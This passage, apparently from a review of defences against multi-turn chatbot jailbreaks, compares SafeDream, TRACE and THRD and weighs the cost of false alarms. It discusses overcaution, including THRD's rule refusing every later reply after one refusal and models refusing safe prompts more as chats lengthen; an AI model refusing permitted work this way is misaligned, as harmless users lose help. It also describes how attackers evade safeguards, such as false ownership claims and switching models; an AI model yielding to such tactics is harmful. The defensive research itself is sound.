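SafeDream decides after the user's message and before the reply, so an alarm with a lead of zero still prevents the harmful reply. A longer lead is useful if earlier replies already contain part of the harmful information, or if the operator wants time to try a milder response first. Otherwise, a longer lead only makes the system withhold help sooner.

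SafeDream takes the internal state of the chatbot, Qwen2.5-7B, just before each reply and converts it into a risk score $r_t$. It then accumulates evidence with CUSUM, a standard method for detecting a change in a series:

$$G_t = \max\left(0,\; G_{t-1} + \ln\frac{r_t}{1-r_t} - \kappa\right).$$

The baseline $\kappa$ is the average log-odds of risk in benign conversations, and SafeDream raises an alarm when $G_t$ reaches a threshold. Suppose $\kappa = -3$ and the threshold is 4. Risk scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 give $G_t$ values of 0.80, 2.42 and 4.57, so SafeDream raises the alarm at the third exchange, even though no score is above 0.30.

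When $G_t$ is close to the threshold, SafeDream also uses a small network to predict how the chatbot's state would change over the next three exchanges. It runs eight simulations with messages drawn from known attacks and eight with benign messages. If the attack messages would increase $G$ much more than the benign ones, SafeDream raises the alarm immediately.

The average lead was between 1.06 and 1.20 exchanges on three collections of attacks, and the false-alarm rate on the benign twins was between 6.6% and 8.0%. On the largest collection, removing the simulation cut the lead from 1.11 to 0.53 exchanges. Simulating only attack messages raised the false-alarm rate from 7.9% to 25.6%, because almost any conversation looks dangerous if the user is assumed to turn hostile.

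The lead depends heavily on what counts as compliance. If a flag from one classifier is enough to count, SafeDream's lead on the largest collection falls from 1.11 to −1.53, so on average the alarm comes after a reply that at least one classifier flags as harmful. SafeDream still had a longer lead than the alternatives under every definition. The formula averages over all attacks but is undefined for the 11% that never raised an alarm, and Yan and colleagues don't explain how they handled those.

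Long harmless chats could also cause false alarms. If $\kappa$ is exactly the benign average, $G_t$ doesn't tend to fall during a harmless conversation, and it can't go below zero. Random ups and downs would then eventually carry it over any threshold. The conversations in the largest collection average only about five exchanges, too few to reveal this problem.

### TRACE: choosing among three actions

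TurnGate and SafeDream can only pass or refuse. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train the chatbot itself to choose among three actions. Before each reply, it writes a hidden assessment of the conversation that lists any signs of manipulation and makes the best case for both a benign and a hostile reading. It then gives a score from 1 to 5, which determines the action:

| Score | Conversation so far | Action |
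|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benign | Answer fully |
| 2 | Sensitive but benign | Answer fully |
| 3 | Heading toward harm, but the current question is answerable | Answer in general terms |
| 4 | Disguised request that needs harmful content | Decline or redirect |
| 5 | Openly harmful | Decline or redirect |

The training data contain 4,000 attacks, 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 sensitive but benign conversations. The sensitive ones build up over several exchanges to a question that sounds dangerous but isn't. Reinforcement learning penalized the model as much for refusing a benign request as for answering it with harmful content, so the model couldn't improve its reward by refusing whenever it was unsure.

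With TRACE, attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time on average across seven methods, compared with 74.9% against the same chatbot without it. The two methods not used in training succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time. On two sets of harmless prompts that sound risky, the chatbot gave full answers 93.3% of the time with TRACE and 93.0% without it. The figure for STAIR, the next-best defence against the attacks, was 53.1%.

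Those benign tests use single prompts, so they don't measure how often TRACE would refuse or water down a reply in a long harmless conversation. TRACE rarely found signs of manipulation in benign multi-turn conversations, which is encouraging. Miah and colleagues added the 600 sensitive conversations at the same time as reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much each contributed. TRACE also writes an average of 251 tokens of hidden assessment before replying in an ordinary conversation.

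### THRD: no training, but permanent refusal

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, get three levels of response without any training, by prompting a language model to make separate judgments. One prompt rates the current message from 1 to 5 ($R$). Another asks whether the history suggests a harmful aim, and a third asks whether the previous reply might help someone do harm. The last two combine into a history score $\Omega$, and the total is

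$$F = R + \left(1 - \frac{R-1}{4}\right)\Omega.$$

History matters most when the current message looks innocent. The chatbot answers normally if $F$ is at most 2.0, answers with safety constraints if it is above 2.0 but at most 3.5, and refuses above that. Suppose $\Omega = 2$. A message rated 2 would get a normal answer without the history, but with it $F = 2 + 0.75 \times 2 = 3.5$, so the chatbot answers with safety constraints. A message rated 3 gets $F = 4$ and a refusal. A total that does not fall over three exchanges also brings a small penalty.

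Two attack methods, each tested on two chatbots, succeeded between 0.2% and 4.0% of the time. One chatbot's refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts rose from 9.6% to 12.4%, and the other's rose from 16.0% to 18.8%. Ma and colleagues picked the best of several prompt wordings on this test, so the rates may be slightly optimistic. The judgments take 15 to 22 seconds per exchange on one graphics card, too slow for most live chat.

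After one refusal, THRD refuses everything else in the conversation. In one test, removing this rule raised attack success from 1.6% to 5.2%, so it does stop some attackers from recovering after a refusal. But XSTest uses single prompts, so it can't measure how the rule affects harmless users. Suppose each exchange in a 20-exchange conversation has an independent 1% chance of triggering a false refusal. The user loses an average of 0.2 replies if each refusal affects only one reply, but about 2 if the first refusal blocks the rest of the conversation. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may be too conservative for general-purpose systems.

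### Chatbots' own refusals in long conversations

Even without a detector, refusals may become more common as a harmless conversation continues. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) introduces MS-XSB, a test with 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each. Each prompt is safe within its scenario, such as a magical world or a translation exercise, but might look dangerous outside it.

DeepSeek-R1 fully answered 70% of the first five prompts and 56% of all 20, so it fully answered only about 51% of the last 15. Qwen2-VL's rate fell from just under 40% to 27%. Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline to errors in earlier replies, which then became part of the context. A refusal could encourage further refusals in the same way, though the effect would be weaker than THRD's permanent refusal.

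The test set-up suggests a simpler explanation for the decline. The models received the scenario only with the first prompt, and after that only the new prompt and up to four of their own previous replies. By the later prompts, they no longer had the description that made the questions safe, so some of the refusals may have been reasonable. All four are also older open models. For both reasons, the decline is weak evidence about current chatbots that keep the whole conversation in context.

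### How the response changes the cost of a false alarm

Shen and colleagues suggest clarifying questions as a future extension. A service could also send a conversation to human reviewers. The table compares five possible responses to the same alarm.

| Response | Cost to a harmless user | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for clarification | One extra message | Lie about the purpose |
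| Answer safely in part | Less detail in one reply | Collect general information |
| Refuse one reply | One lost reply | Rephrase and try again |
| Send to review | Some loss of privacy | Use the reply until someone intervenes |
| End the conversation | Every later reply | Start a new conversation |

When a false alarm comes at exchange 5 of a 20-exchange conversation, the user loses one reply if the system refuses only that reply, but 16 replies if it ends the conversation. The detector's false-alarm rate is the same in both cases.

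A service should therefore require stronger evidence for a harsher response. Let $p$ be the probability that the conversation is an attack. A response is worth using if

$$p > \frac{c}{c + h},$$

where $c$ is its cost in a harmless conversation and $h$ is the harm it prevents in an attack. Suppose that a successful attack does as much damage as 100 lost replies, and that refusing one reply stops half of all attacks. Refusal is then worthwhile when $p$ is above $1/(1+50)$, or about 2%. If ending the conversation stops every attack, it prevents another 50 units of harm but costs 15 more replies, so it becomes the better choice only above $15/(15+50)$, or about 23%.

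Clarifying questions are easy to ask, but real attackers are good at answering them. Mascellino reports that the attackers in Talos's logs often got help by claiming to own the systems they were targeting. In one case, a model first described a bulk-mail operation as close to phishing, then reversed that assessment after a single unverified claim about the recipients. A clarifying question is therefore most useful when the answer changes what help is appropriate, or when the service can verify the answer.

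Review gives attackers less feedback than a refusal does, especially if it happens in the background, as with Anthropic's self-assessment. It suits cases where one more reply would do little damage. It can't replace a block at the closure turn, because the user would already have the last piece of information by the time of the review.

Ending a conversation also protects less than the calculation assumes if the attacker can start another one or switch to a different model. Some attackers in Talos's logs switched models. Detecting a harmful task spread over separate conversations requires monitoring that connects them.
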